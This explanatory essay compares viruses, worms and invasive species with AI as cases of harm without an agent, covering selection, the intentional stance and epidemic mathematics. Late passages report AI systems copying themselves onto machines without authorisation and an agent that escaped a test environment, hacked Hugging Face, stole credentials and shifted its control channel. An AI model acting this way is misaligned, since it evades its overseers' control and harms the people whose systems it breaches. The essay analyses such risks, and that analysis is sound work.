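# Pathogens, computer worms and invasive species as models of AI harm without an agent

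## Harm without an agent, and the argument from it to AI

SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, is a strand of genetic material in a shell of protein and fat. It has no senses or memory, and it does nothing outside a living cell. Inside a cell, the cell's own machinery builds new particles from the viral genes, and these spread to other cells and, through exhaled air, to other people. This process has killed millions of people since the end of 2019, although the virus has no aims.

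Computer worms and invasive species have also done large-scale damage without intending to. A worm is a program that copies itself between computers over a network without human help. An invasive species is one that people have moved outside its native range, where it spreads and does harm. Since about 2000, a number of technologists, philosophers and biologists have argued that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe in a similar way, by spreading and adapting, whether or not it has goals. This idea does not fit easily into the categories normally used in the debate. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), for instance, divides the scenarios into accidents and misuse on one side and AI systems with goals contrary to human interests on the other. A self-spreading system without goals is closest to an accident, but "accident" suggests a single event, whereas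 such a system could keep spreading as an epidemic does.

### What the terms mean

Agentless harm is harm from a process in which nothing that spreads or acts has a goal, a plan or a mind, though a person may have started the process. Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn’t need a mind to run amok*, recounts how Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a worm in November 1988. Within a day it had infected some 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time. Morris had intentions, but the worm kept copying itself without any of its own and without any further decision from him.

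A water weed that chokes a lake fits the definition completely. Animals fit it less well, because they have goals. A rat on an island wants food, a mate and somewhere to hide, though it doesn't want the island's birds to go extinct. Rat invasions therefore support a slightly different claim, that many animals pursuing small goals can together cause a disaster that none of them intended. This claim may be more useful for AI, since it is far from obvious that AI systems have no goals.

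A replicator is anything whose own features lead to more copies of it being made, so that variants better at getting copied become more common. *Evolution at the Origins of Life?* defines a replicator more narrowly, as an entity that can make copies of itself, and attributes this definition to the biologist Richard Dawkins. Taken strictly, that would exclude viruses, because the infected cell does the copying. A replicator's host is the organism, machine, person or model whose resources it uses to make copies.

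Selection is the change in a population that results when some heritable variants leave more copies than others. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) lists three conditions for it, which come from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must differ, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and different variants must propagate at different rates. These conditions don't require genes or living matter. They also don't specify who or what does the selecting, so they apply to dog breeding as well as to evolution in the wild.

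Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever has them can run a copy. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. An AI agent is an AI model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that let it carry out many steps towards a task by itself, whether or not it has a mind.

Having a goal, in the ordinary sense, takes more than regularly producing an effect. Someone who wants coffee represents an outcome that has not happened yet, picks actions because they seem likely to bring it about, and picks others when those fail, such as going to a café if the kitchen is locked. A virus particle has no part that represents an outcome, and it does not switch to another action when it lands on the wrong surface.

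AI agents are harder to classify. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines agency purely by behaviour, as consistently steering outcomes towards a target despite obstacles, and deliberately leaves out consciousness and desire. By that definition, an AI agent that hits an error and finds a way round it shows at least some agency. The philosopher Maarten Boudry requires much more in *What Does AI Want?*. He describes the goals of evolved creatures as drives that hold in every context and come with a sense of self and an impulse to stay alive, whereas the "goals" of a digital system are narrow targets that depend on the context and on what people programmed. The ordinary sense of "agency" falls somewhere between these two. Arguments from viruses and worms are attractive partly because they don't require settling whether AI systems are agents.

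### The argument step by step

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some things without goals or minds have caused catastrophes.
2. What made them dangerous was a short list of properties: copying, growth by multiplication, use of hosts' resources, adaptation, and arrival in an environment unprepared for them.
3. AI systems have these properties or could acquire them.
4. So AI could cause a catastrophe without having goals or a mind.

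Hardly anyone disputes that mindless things have caused catastrophes. Biology also has many smaller cases in which a very simple organism gets the better of a more intelligent one. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of a 2026 paper on AI and evolution, cites the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects. Hendrycks describes the lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle. An infected ant climbs to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats both ant and fluke. Hendrycks's explanation for this apparent scheme is that flukes with this effect on ants left more offspring.

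The argument relies more on the list of properties. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, gave an early version of the list in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Joy wrote that robots, engineered organisms and nanobots share a "dangerous amplifying factor" that a bomb lacks, because they can make more of themselves. Ten doublings turn one copy into about a thousand, and ten more take the number past a million. Most of the growth comes late, and people who notice it a few doublings late face a problem many times larger. Growth of this kind takes off only when each case leads, on average, to more than one new case. Writers who doubt that computers will supplant humans have also singled out self-replication. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* holds that computers cannot supplant humans unless they learn to replicate entirely without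 human help and keep getting better at it.

A weakness of the list is that it comes from looking at disasters, and many things that never became disasters would nearly pass it too. Cold viruses copy themselves in people's cells, multiply and adapt, and most people recover in a week or so. Joy, who had spent much of a 25-year career on computer networks, thought in 2000 that runaway copying on a network would at worst disable a machine or take down a service. The properties make a catastrophe possible, but how bad each case gets depends on quantities the list leaves out, such as the damage to each host and the time before anyone responds.

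AI fits the list fairly easily on copying, since weights are a file and computers copy files perfectly. In an interview, Tufts Now's *Daniel Dennett’s Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that software combines faithful copying with very fast mutation, and that together these produce evolution, which "can get out of hand". He likened AI to rats and pigeons, which live well among people who do not control their breeding, and to feral pigs, whose ancestors' breeding people did control. An essay he wrote the same year, excerpted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, repeats Joy's contrast: "unlike nuclear bombs, these weapons can reproduce." The weapons he meant are AI programs that pass for people, and he feared they would make real people lose trust in one another.

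Using a host's resources can cause harm without any motive. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out that AI systems and people draw on common resources, so a system that copied itself efficiently would sooner or later divert something people need to survive. People would presumably notice and react, however, and "sooner or later" leaves that out. As for the unprepared environment, Azhar recalls that in 1988 the internet did not reach most businesses and households. A worm released today could reach far more of them, although it would also meet defenders with decades of practice.

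Adaptation is the property people argue about most. Hendrycks thinks a population of AI agents could meet all of Lewontin's conditions, since agents will differ, developers build new ones from old ones, and the more useful ones spread. But dog breeding meets those conditions too. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry wrote the paper behind the announcement about rabies, *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*. It therefore separates "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without them. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that so far only breeders have selected AI systems. Companies and customers favour obedient, helpful systems, and developers retrain the ones that misbehave. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this does not fully hold for models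 with open weights, because these are easy to copy and modify, and many different users decide which versions spread. Boudry considers those users breeders too, like the many people who bred crops and dogs in medieval times.

Boudry seems right that selection by many human choosers differs from natural selection in the wild. Still, the case for harm without an agent requires only that selection without human control could start, and Boudry expects that some AI systems will one day reproduce in the wild, through accident or malice. There is no agreed way to tell when a system is close to doing so. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeder and ecosystem but say that regulators cannot use it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

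The argument concludes only that AI could cause a catastrophe without goals or a mind. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reach a similar conclusion without relying on replicators. They argue that catastrophic risk from AI does not require consciousness, hostility or an intention to harm. They also warn that showing severe disruption is possible is a much weaker result than showing a path to extinction. People live in many places and circumstances, so an argument for extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail. This warning applies equally to the argument from viruses.

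### Existence proof or predictive model

Some people who compare AI with a virus offer the virus as an existence proof. It is a counterexample to the claim that nothing can do great harm unless it has a mind, and one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Others offer the virus as a predictive model. They say that AI would spread as pathogens do, and that the measures that stop pathogens would, with changes, stop AI. This second use requires AI to resemble pathogens in the respects that the predictions depend on, and the counterexample does not show that it does.

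Landslides and pandemics both kill people without having minds, so either one refutes the general claim that harm requires an agent, yet nobody forecasts AI from landslides. Viruses, worms and invasive species add to the argument only through the properties they might share with AI. Relying on those properties means showing that these examples are good models of AI, which is harder than showing that harm can occur without an agent.

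The dispute between Boudry and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry shows that a virus can prove that harm without an agent is possible and still be a poor model of AI. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had asked whether the world was nearing "a kind of Wuhan moment" for AI. Boudry answered that the virus behind the pandemic came from a lineage that had spent hundreds of millions of years under selection for transmission, in bats and other animals, whereas AI systems have been under human control from the start. If Boudry is right about both histories, SARS-CoV-2 still proves that a mindless thing can kill millions, but it is a poor guide to how an AI system would behave on its first day loose on the internet, because AI systems have not undergone the long selection that made the virus good at spreading.

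In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) say that Boudry misread them. They agree that the virus evolved in the wild first and that AI may be only at the first steps. They say they meant that experts knew the conceivable routes to new animal-borne diseases before 2020, and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes. This makes the pandemic a lesson about foresight, which depends much less on a virus resembling a program. The claim about what experts knew is also open to doubt, since Boudry expects most virologists to deny that anyone had mapped every route, and notes that many epidemiologists had thought influenza the most likely source of the next pandemic.

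Anyone who adopts the model has to accept its reassuring predictions as well as its alarming ones. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry infer from antibiotic resistance that any imperfect control over AI copying will favour the variants that escape it. Boudry accepts that prediction and adds others from the same biology, in which parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, viruses often become less lethal, and arms races seldom end in a permanent win for one side. The point about lethality is weaker than it looks because, as Boudry grants in a footnote, selection acts on how well a virus spreads, not on harm as such.

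Some writers shift from one use to the other. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that collects historical parallels for the risks of superintelligent AI, presents cancer as a case of power-seeking without any "concept of 'ambition'". A tumour draws a blood supply to itself and evades the immune system without planning to. The essay then predicts that an AI system will recognise that seizing infrastructure raises its score and rationally seek to do so. Cancer shows that something can grow at its host's expense without planning, but it doesn't support the essay's prediction, which is about a system that recognises and reasons.

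### Why a thing without goals would harm anyone

Many critics reply that an AI with no goals has no reason to hurt people. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* argues that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it, and AI systems did not go through that selection. Boudry argues that a language model will sit idle forever if nobody asks it anything.

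This has some force against stories of a machine that schemes for power. It doesn't rule out agentless harm, because a thing can cause harm without having a reason to, as the rabies virus does when it infects a dog. Boudry concedes that a virus may not want to kill anyone and "can still wreak plenty of havoc", and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. It is also not very reassuring that a system stays idle until someone starts it. Morris's worm would have stayed idle too, but Morris had to start it only once for it to keep spreading.

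The stronger part of the objection is the point about natural selection. If AI systems never went through it, they lack a survival instinct, but they also lack everything else that selection gave viruses, such as surface proteins that fit human cells. Something with neither goals nor that history might be bad at spreading. AI systems could instead acquire the ability through training, since developers train them to write software, find security flaws and finish long tasks, all of which help a program spread between computers. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite experiments in which AI systems exploited weaknesses in other machines and copied themselves there without authorisation, and they state that evolution played no part in this. A virus is no precedent for skills that come from training, and a worm like Morris's is only a partial one, because its programmer fixed in advance everything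 it could do.

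## Why viruses, genes and worms seem to have purposes

It is hard to describe a virus without saying that it tries to get past the immune system, or a worm without saying that it looks for new machines. Biologists and security researchers often talk this way, and others usually don't take them to mean that the virus or worm has a plan. People talk about AI agents in the same way, and some of them mean it literally. Whether they are right depends on what makes each of these things seem to have a purpose.

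### How copying comes to look like planning

Suppose a virus population contains two variants, and one leaves 10% more copies per generation than the other. The better variant starts at 1% of the population, a ratio of 1 to 99. Each generation multiplies that ratio by 1.1, so after n generations it is 1.1ⁿ/99. The better variant becomes the majority when 1.1ⁿ passes 99, which happens in the 49th generation. Its share is about 2.6% after ten generations, 15% after thirty and 54% after fifty, and it passes 99% before the hundredth.

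The calculation assumes a steady advantage and enough copies for luck to even out. In the standard model of random reproduction, the line of a single new particle with the same advantage would die out about four times in five. The calculation does not include any purpose for the better variant. Its advantage might come from a surface protein that grips human cells slightly more tightly. After hundreds of such replacements, most features of the virus help it to spread, and the versions that did worse have gone. To someone who sees only the survivors, the virus looks engineered. Apparent purpose is this appearance of aiming at something in a thing that does not represent any aim.

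The appearance of purpose is most striking when one organism changes another's behaviour. The rabies virus moves along the nerves from a bite wound to the brain and then to the salivary glands. Infected dogs often become aggressive and have trouble swallowing, so saliva full of virus collects in their mouths just when they are most likely to bite. The explanation by selection is that viral lineages present in the saliva at that time infected more animals. This may not explain everything, since other brain inflammations can also make animals aggressive, and the biting could have begun as damage that happened to spread the virus. People with rabies have similar symptoms, including throat spasms when they try to drink, but they almost never infect anyone. Their symptoms don't help the virus spread, and occur because the virus affects human nerves in roughly the same way as a dog's.

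The fungus *Ophiocordyceps unilateralis* looks even more like a planner. Some days after its spores get into a carpenter ant, the ant leaves the nest, climbs a plant, clamps its jaws onto a leaf and dies there. A stalk then grows out of its head and drops spores where other ants walk below. In one Thai forest, most of the dead ants hang about 25 centimetres up, where the air is cool and damp enough for the fungus to grow well. The fungus has no nervous system and cannot survey a forest. This behaviour evolved over a very long time because lineages whose chemistry left ants in worse places produced fewer spores.

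### When talk of purposes helps, and when it misleads

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins treated genes as the things that such purposes serve. In his account, genes are replicators and bodies are their vehicles. A body lasts one lifetime, while copies of a gene can last for millions of years, so features persist if they get genes copied, whether or not they help the body. Dawkins later extended the account to effects outside the body, which makes the ant's bite as much an effect of fungal genes as the stalk is. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett took up Dawkins's view that people are survival machines for their genes, and recalled his surprise when philosophers dismissed it as too radical, since the biology behind it was uncontroversial.

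The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith accepts the biology behind this account but argues that selection doesn't need faithful copiers. Offspring need only resemble their parents, even if every individual is unique. He debated the account with Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2011), two years after his book of the same name appeared. Dennett replies that these are marginal cases, which a defender of replicators can accept. If Godfrey-Smith is right, apparent purpose can arise more easily, because it doesn't require exact copying.

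Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, explained why talk of purposes works so well on things that have none in the ordinary sense. His example was a chess computer. An opponent could in principle predict its next move by tracing the electrical events inside it (the physical stance) or by following its program (the design stance), but with the best machines of the time neither was practical, even for their designers. The opponent does better to take what Dennett called the intentional stance, which means supposing that the computer has information about the board and wants to win, then asking which move would be most reasonable. Dennett defined an intentional system as anything whose behaviour people can explain and predict in this way, and he added that the definition doesn't say that the system really has beliefs and desires.

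The method works wherever there is reason to expect good design, and selection is one such reason. Dennett suggested that a visitor to a planet full of unfamiliar moving things could work out what threatens them and what they need, then predict that they would mostly avoid the threats and seek what they need. Similarly, a virologist can ask what a virus "would want" to do about a vaccine and correctly expect variants with altered surface proteins to spread.

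Predictions based on a pathogen's apparent purpose can also fail. Measles vaccines have been in use since the 1960s and still work, although evading them would help the virus spread. Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, explains that selection can only filter variants. A suitable variant spreads if it turns up, but nothing makes it turn up. He discusses snails whose parasite castrates them. The snails may evolve the best response. If they don't, the parasites may wipe out both the snails and themselves, or the two may continue in a half-stable cycle.

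Dennett calls the reasons found from this stance "free-floating rationales". The reason the ant dies at 25 centimetres is that the fungus grows well there, though neither the ant nor the fungus ever had that reason in mind. The rationale identifies which effect of the behaviour explains why it persists. The dead ant also weighs down its leaf a little, but that effect explains nothing about the behaviour's persistence. One could fairly object that the rationale adds no cause to the account of variation and copying, and makes nothing more predictable than that account already did.

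*Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory* argues that the intentional stance is circular, because if belief and desire make sense only from within the stance, nobody can explain the stance as the habit of attributing beliefs and desires. This is a serious problem for a theory of what belief is, but it doesn't undermine the virologist's shorthand. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, complains that Dennett makes attributing thoughts look like guesswork under two very mild constraints, which are to assume rationality and to attribute no more than the behaviour requires. Dennett answers that these constraints are not mild at all. Bennett's worry seems more pressing for AI, because a loose standard lets people attribute a rich mental life to anything that writes fluent sentences.

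Working biologists mostly defend the idiom because it is quick. Gardner (2019) points out that people who are stumped by a logical problem in abstract form can easily solve it when it is about agents with goals, and thinks biologists would miss important effects if they could talk only about gene frequencies. David Queller, a biologist who took part in the exchange with Godfrey-Smith, asks whether selection would favour a gene that gives a full sibling one extra offspring but deprives a half sibling of three. Someone who imagines the gene maximising its own copies can answer at once, while a full genetic model takes far longer to set up. Full siblings share half their genes by descent and half siblings a quarter, so the gain counts for 1/2 and the loss for 3/4, and the gene does not spread.

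The philosopher Samir Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, accepts that talk of goals is useful and asks when it stops being so. He argues that treating an organism as an agent works only if its traits evolved because they all contribute to one overall goal, its fitness. He calls this condition unity of purpose. In some fruit flies, genes on the X chromosome disrupt the production of sperm that carry a Y. This leaves the fly with far fewer working sperm, which harms the fly but helps the X chromosome, so the disruption can't be explained by any benefit to the fly. Okasha's other example is an ant infected with the lancet fluke, a parasite that makes ants climb blades of grass at night. The ant's foraging serves the ant and its climbing serves the fluke, as if one animal had two incompatible goals. The same is true of an ant infected with *Ophiocordyceps*.

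Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual as maximising*, uses the method of Okasha's earlier work to argue against that work, and concludes that there is probably no general quantity that individuals maximise. If so, "fitness" is less of a single goal than Okasha's account requires. A weaker condition might still be enough, namely that an organism's traits mostly don't work against each other. A virus meets this condition fairly well, because its few genes usually leave the cell in the same particle and spread or fail together. That makes the virus agent-like in Okasha's sense, where "goal" is openly a metaphor, but doesn't give it an actual goal.

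Godfrey-Smith thinks this way of talking influences people too strongly. *Reply to Peter Godfrey-Smith on selfish memes* (2013) quotes him describing two kinds of story with a special psychological power. In one, a large and kindly agent intends everything for the best. In the other, small hidden agents are "pursuing agendas that cross-cut or oppose our own interests". His examples of the second kind are demons, Freud's id, selfish genes and memes (ideas regarded as replicators). He borrows the term "Darwinian paranoia" for the habit of seeing plots in evolution. Stories about scheming machines fit the pattern rather well, which is a reason to check them carefully but not evidence that they are false.

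Dennett replied that he had expected the book to show many biologists misled by such thinking, but found none in it. Queller doubted that small agents are especially seductive, since belief in gods has been much more successful than belief in imps. Godfrey-Smith conceded that he had not tallied the good and bad results. He also narrowed his criticism to the view that evolution itself is a contest between agents, and said he had no objection to adaptation.

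Godfrey-Smith gives an example where the agent's-eye view misleads. In a population, some organisms carry gene A and others carry gene B. Each gene makes its carrier release a useful chemical, which puts the carrier at some disadvantage. A third type releases nothing, and organisms with both genes die. If carriers of A live mostly beside carriers of B, and the third type mostly beside each other, then A and B both spread, even though the help from A never reaches another copy of A. Anyone looking for a selfish gene that gets the benefit would expect the helping to die out. Godfrey-Smith thinks calling A and B partners adds nothing to the fact that they live side by side and help each other. The example is a model, not an observed population, so it shows how the agent's-eye view can fail but not that it often does.

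### Selection, a designer, or a model of the situation

A computer worm, by contrast, looks purposeful because it carries out a programmer's purpose. It scans for machines with a particular flaw and copies itself onto them because the programmer wrote instructions to do that. Worms usually don't evolve, since their copies are normally exact and a random change to a program is much more likely to break it than to improve it, so better versions are generally made by people. Some malicious programs do change their appearance with every copy to get past antivirus software, but they use a routine that a programmer wrote.

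Something can seem to have a purpose because selection shaped it, because someone designed it, or because it acts on its own model of its situation. In the last case the appearance is accurate, because the thing has a goal in the ordinary sense. These sources can also combine. For example, selection gave people hunger, and a hungry person uses their own model of the town to find a bakery that is still open.

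Behaviour alone does not reveal where an apparent purpose comes from. A marble in a bowl reaches the bottom from any starting point and returns there after a push, yet nobody credits it with a goal. A salmon may be heading for a stream that has dried up, so its goal cannot simply be the place where it ends up. Okasha concludes that if goal-directed processes have anything real in common, it is most likely an inner representation of the end state that helps to cause the process. Even Godfrey-Smith's view that genes code for proteins in a reasonable sense does not commit him to saying that a virus's genes represent an end state such as an epidemic.

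Such a representation is hard to find directly, so one has to ask what it would enable a thing to do. In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, the social theorist Jon Elster identifies two things that people can do and selection cannot: wait for a better option, and accept a loss for a later gain. Suppose a protein has three forms, where B works better than A, and C works best. If mutation can turn A into B or C, but cannot turn B into C, a population at A would end up better off if B did not spread before C appeared. But if B appears first, selection spreads it, and C is out of reach. Now suppose instead that B works worse than A, and that C can be reached only through B. A person would accept the loss to get to C, as investors do, but selection removes B and the population stays at A. Elster allows that luck or a changing environment sometimes gets a population to C anyway, but there is no general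 mechanism for it.

This is the difference between blind adaptation, which improves things by variation and selection without forecasting what will work, and strategic adaptation, which uses a model of the situation, including what opponents will do. Dennett thinks the difference is one of degree, because some engineers habitually adopt whatever solution occurs to them, and no real system, human or otherwise, tracks good reasons perfectly. That seems right, but the difference can still be very large, and Elster's three proteins are a case where it matters.

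Giving up a present gain for a later one is therefore good evidence of a model, but selection could also produce this behaviour without any foresight. Young squirrels that have never seen a winter still bury nuts in autumn, a habit that benefited their ancestors in every generation. Telling these apart requires changing the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes with it. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson's tests, which Okasha describes, do this with rats. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes that food unattractive to it. If the rat keeps pressing, it is acting from habit. The experimenter can also make the food depend on a different action and see whether the rat learns the new connection. Okasha considers it too strict to require this second ability for having goals, since an animal could act on beliefs and desires without being able to learn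 every new link between cause and effect.

Solving a problem that neither the thing nor its ancestors have met is another sign of purpose, but it can also mislead. *Portia* spiders make long detours to reach their prey, even when the route takes the prey out of sight, and they scan the ground beforehand as if planning. Experiments found that a simple rule about horizontal lines in the spider's field of view produces the right path without a plan. Scrub jays are a stronger case. They delay storing food while other birds are watching and choose places out of the others' view, and the researchers who study them argue that only beliefs and desires can explain this. If they are right, Elster was wrong to call such abilities specifically human.

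### A virus, a worm and an AI agent

Some viruses seem to pass the test of waiting, but they are no stronger a case than the squirrel. Herpes simplex can lie dormant in nerve cells for years and become active when its host is ill or under stress. Dormancy helped past lineages last until there were new people to infect, and the virus behaves the same way in a patient who will never meet anyone again. Nor does any particle work out a response to a new drug. The population adapts only if a resistant variant already exists or arises by chance.

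A programmer can also make a worm wait until a set date, but the programmer makes the forecast behind that date. If defenders repair the flaw that an ordinary worm exploits, the worm keeps trying to exploit it on every machine it reaches, much as Dickinson's habitual rat keeps pressing the lever.

An AI agent does much better, at least on the surface. An agent asked to repair a program often starts by reading files and writing a test, neither of which repairs anything. If one method fails, it tries another, even when the program was written that morning. If the user asks for a different repair halfway through, the agent usually changes course. The doubt that the *Portia* spider raises still applies, because these systems learn from enormous amounts of human text and code, and a task that looks new may resemble thousands in the training data. That doubt gets weaker as the tasks get longer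 and more unusual. The fact that training adjusts a model blindly, in small steps, doesn't settle much either, because natural selection is just as blind and, according to Elster, it produced the human ability to look ahead.

Boudry rejects the conclusion that such a system has goals. On Boudry's account, genes have interests because what they do affects how many copies of them there will be. A moth with deceptive wing markings understands nothing, but the deception helps its genes spread. A language model in use has no such stake when it deceives someone, so on this account its output only appears deceptive. Boudry's standard thus depends on where the stake comes from, while Elster's and Dickinson's tests depend on a representation. Under Boudry's standard, a gene has interests and an AI agent has none, whereas under the other, the agent may well have a goal and the gene certainly doesn't.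 Boudry's standard fits badly with ordinary cases, since someone who lies to win at cards has a goal regardless of how the lie affects their descendants.

Boudry has a better argument about unity, which draws on the AI researcher Eric Drexler and on Séb Krier of Google. Many AI products are loose collections of models that start up for one small job and then stop, with no lasting entity that could hold a goal. Okasha's condition would count against calling such a collection an agent, as it does for the ant with the fluke. The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development, replied to Krier that people inside the leading laboratories talk about the motivations of AI systems because it is useful and predictive. That is Dennett's defence of the intentional stance, and it has the same limit, since it would also justify talking about the motives of a chess computer.

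Readers of Boudry's essay cited in response an incident in which an agent system running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. It stole credentials and moved its control channel between public services, which one reader called functional self-preservation. The behaviour looks like strategic adaptation, and no virus particle or ordinary worm could have improvised it. It is weaker evidence of a wish to survive, because a system trying only to finish its task would have had reason to take the same steps. Dickinson's first test suggests a way to distinguish a wish to survive from an effort to finish the task, which is to withdraw the task and see whether the system still tries to keep running.

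## Pandemics and the conditions for epidemic spread

A rough forecast of an epidemic needs only the number of people each infected person infects per day, and for how long, so it does not depend on whether a virus has goals. Kermack and McKendrick (1927), in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, built a theory from these quantities to explain why epidemics end. They showed that an epidemic can end while there are still people left to infect and the germ is no weaker, contrary to the usual explanations at the time.

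### The susceptible-infected-recovered model

The SIR model, the simplest version of their theory, sorts people into three groups. Susceptible people can catch the disease, infected people can pass it on, and recovered people are immune. The dead also count as recovered, because the model assumes they no longer infect anyone.

Let s, i and r be the shares of the population in these groups, so that s + i + r = 1. Each infected person has β contacts a day that are close enough to pass on the disease, and a share s of those contacts are with susceptible people. Infected people therefore cause βsi new infections a day between them. They recover or die at a rate γ, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. This gives three equations for how the shares change over time:

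ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − γi

dr/dt = γi

The equations treat everyone as equally susceptible and equally likely to meet anyone else, and they assume that one infection gives lasting immunity.

At the start of an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so an infected person infects an average of β people a day (the transmission rate) for 1/γ days, where γ is the recovery rate. The average number of new infections per case is then R0 = β/γ. If each infected person infects one person every two days (β = 0.5) and stays infectious for five days (γ = 0.2), R0 is 2.5. The number of infected people grows at a rate of β − γ, or 0.3 per day, and doubles about every 2.3 days. A disease with a tenth of that transmission rate that lasted ten times as long would also have an R0 of 2.5, but cases would take about 23 days to double, so R0 alone isn't enough to work out how much time there is to respond.

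The equation for infected people can be written as di/dt = (βs − γ)i. The epidemic grows only while βs exceeds γ, or equivalently while s exceeds 1/R0. If more than 1 − 1/R0 of the population is immune, each case leads on average to less than one new case, and the disease fades out. For an R0 of 2.5, this immunity threshold is 60%, and vaccination can bring a population to it without an epidemic.

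An unchecked epidemic does not stop at 60%. That is the point where the number of infected people is highest, about 23% of the population in this example, and they go on infecting others, though fewer than one each. The end point comes from dividing the equation for s by the equation for r, which gives ds/dr = −R0s. If nearly everyone was susceptible at the start, the solution is s = e^(−R0r). At the end nobody is infected, so r is the share of people who ever caught the disease. Calling that share p gives the final-size equation:

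1 − p = e^(−R0p)

The equation can be solved by trial and error. When R0 = 2.5, setting p = 0.89 makes both sides about 0.11, so the epidemic infects about 89% of people and leaves 11% susceptible.

Small differences in R0 matter most when it is close to 1. At 0.9, one imported case leads to an average of ten cases, including itself, before transmission stops. At 1.1, an epidemic infects about 18% of the population. Kermack and McKendrick thought this sensitivity might explain why large epidemics sometimes break out with very little apparent cause. Their model used population density instead of shares of the population and assumed that crowding raises the number of contacts, so no epidemic can start below a certain density.

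Kermack and McKendrick compared their model's curve with plague deaths in Bombay in 1905 and 1906, which rose to about 900 a week and then fell, and found a rough match. The match is weak support for the model, as they more or less admitted. Plague reaches people from rats through fleas, none of the model's assumptions strictly held, and many formulas produce a curve that rises and falls once.

The 1918 influenza pandemic fits the final-size equation less well. Most estimates of its R0 are around 2, which implies that about 80% of people should have been infected. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that about 500 million people were, a third of the world's population. Mild cases probably went uncounted, but the equation also leaves out non-random mixing and the closure of schools and theatres in many cities. Its result is closer to an upper limit for one uncontrolled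 wave than to a forecast.

### Superspreading

R0 is an average, and few infected people may infect close to that number. *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (Lloyd-Smith et al., 2005) models the number of people each case infects as a negative binomial distribution with mean R0 and dispersion parameter k. The variance is R0 + R0²/k, so a smaller k means fewer people cause most of the infections. The reason may be biological, such as a person who sheds a lot of virus, or situational, such as a choir practice in a badly ventilated room.

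The share of cases that infect nobody is (1 + R0/k)^(−k). With an R0 of 2.5 and a very large k, so that cases differ only by chance, this share is 8%. With the same R0 and a k of 0.1, it is 72%, and the other 28% must infect an average of nine people each to keep the mean at 2.5.

This changes what happens when one infected traveller arrives somewhere new. The probability q that the outbreak dies out solves q = (1 + R0(1 − q)/k)^(−k). For an R0 of 2.5, q is 11% with a very large k, 40% with k = 1 and 86% with k = 0.1. When k is 0.1, most introductions fail because most travellers infect nobody. The ones that succeed usually include somebody who infected many people early on, so they grow explosively at first. If ten such travellers arrive separately, the chance that at least one starts an epidemic is still about 78%. A series of failed introductions is therefore poor evidence that a pathogen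 cannot spread.

Estimates of k vary a lot. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues put it at 0.16 for SARS, a disease caused by a relative of the COVID-19 virus. For COVID-19, *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* estimated about 0.1 from the numbers of imported and local cases in different countries. At that value, roughly 10% of infected people may have caused 80% of the spread. But *Low dispersion in the infectiousness of COVID-19 cases implies difficulty in control* put k at 0.70, based on 9,120 confirmed cases in China. At that value, about half of introductions would die out, and health workers would have to deal with almost every case instead of concentrating on superspreading. *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology* gives a median of 0.14 for COVID-19 but warns that such estimates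 are imprecise. The lower values seem more likely.

### Why pathogens harm their hosts

In the SIR equations, death matters only because it ends an infection, as recovery does. A pathogen's total harm depends on how many people it infects as well as how often it kills. SARS killed about one in ten known patients in 2003, but only 774 people in all, by the World Health Organization (WHO) count. Patients were most infectious after they became ill, so health workers could isolate many of them in time. COVID-19 kills a much smaller share of the people it infects, and they can pass it on before they feel ill. Countries have reported more than 7 million COVID-19 deaths to the WHO, which estimates that the pandemic caused 14.9 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, including unreported deaths and deaths from disrupted medical care.

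The toll of 1918 is less certain. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention gives at least 50 million deaths, whereas *Reassessing the Global Mortality Burden of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic* (Spreeuwenberg, Kroneman and Paget, 2018) estimates about 17 million. If 500 million people were infected, the higher figure means that at least one in ten of them died. Historians often quote a death rate of 2% or 3%, so at least one of these numbers is probably wrong.

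The deaths were a by-product of the viruses copying themselves and did not help them spread. People who die of COVID-19, for example, usually die weeks after infection, when they have mostly stopped infecting others, so their deaths make little difference to how well the virus spreads.

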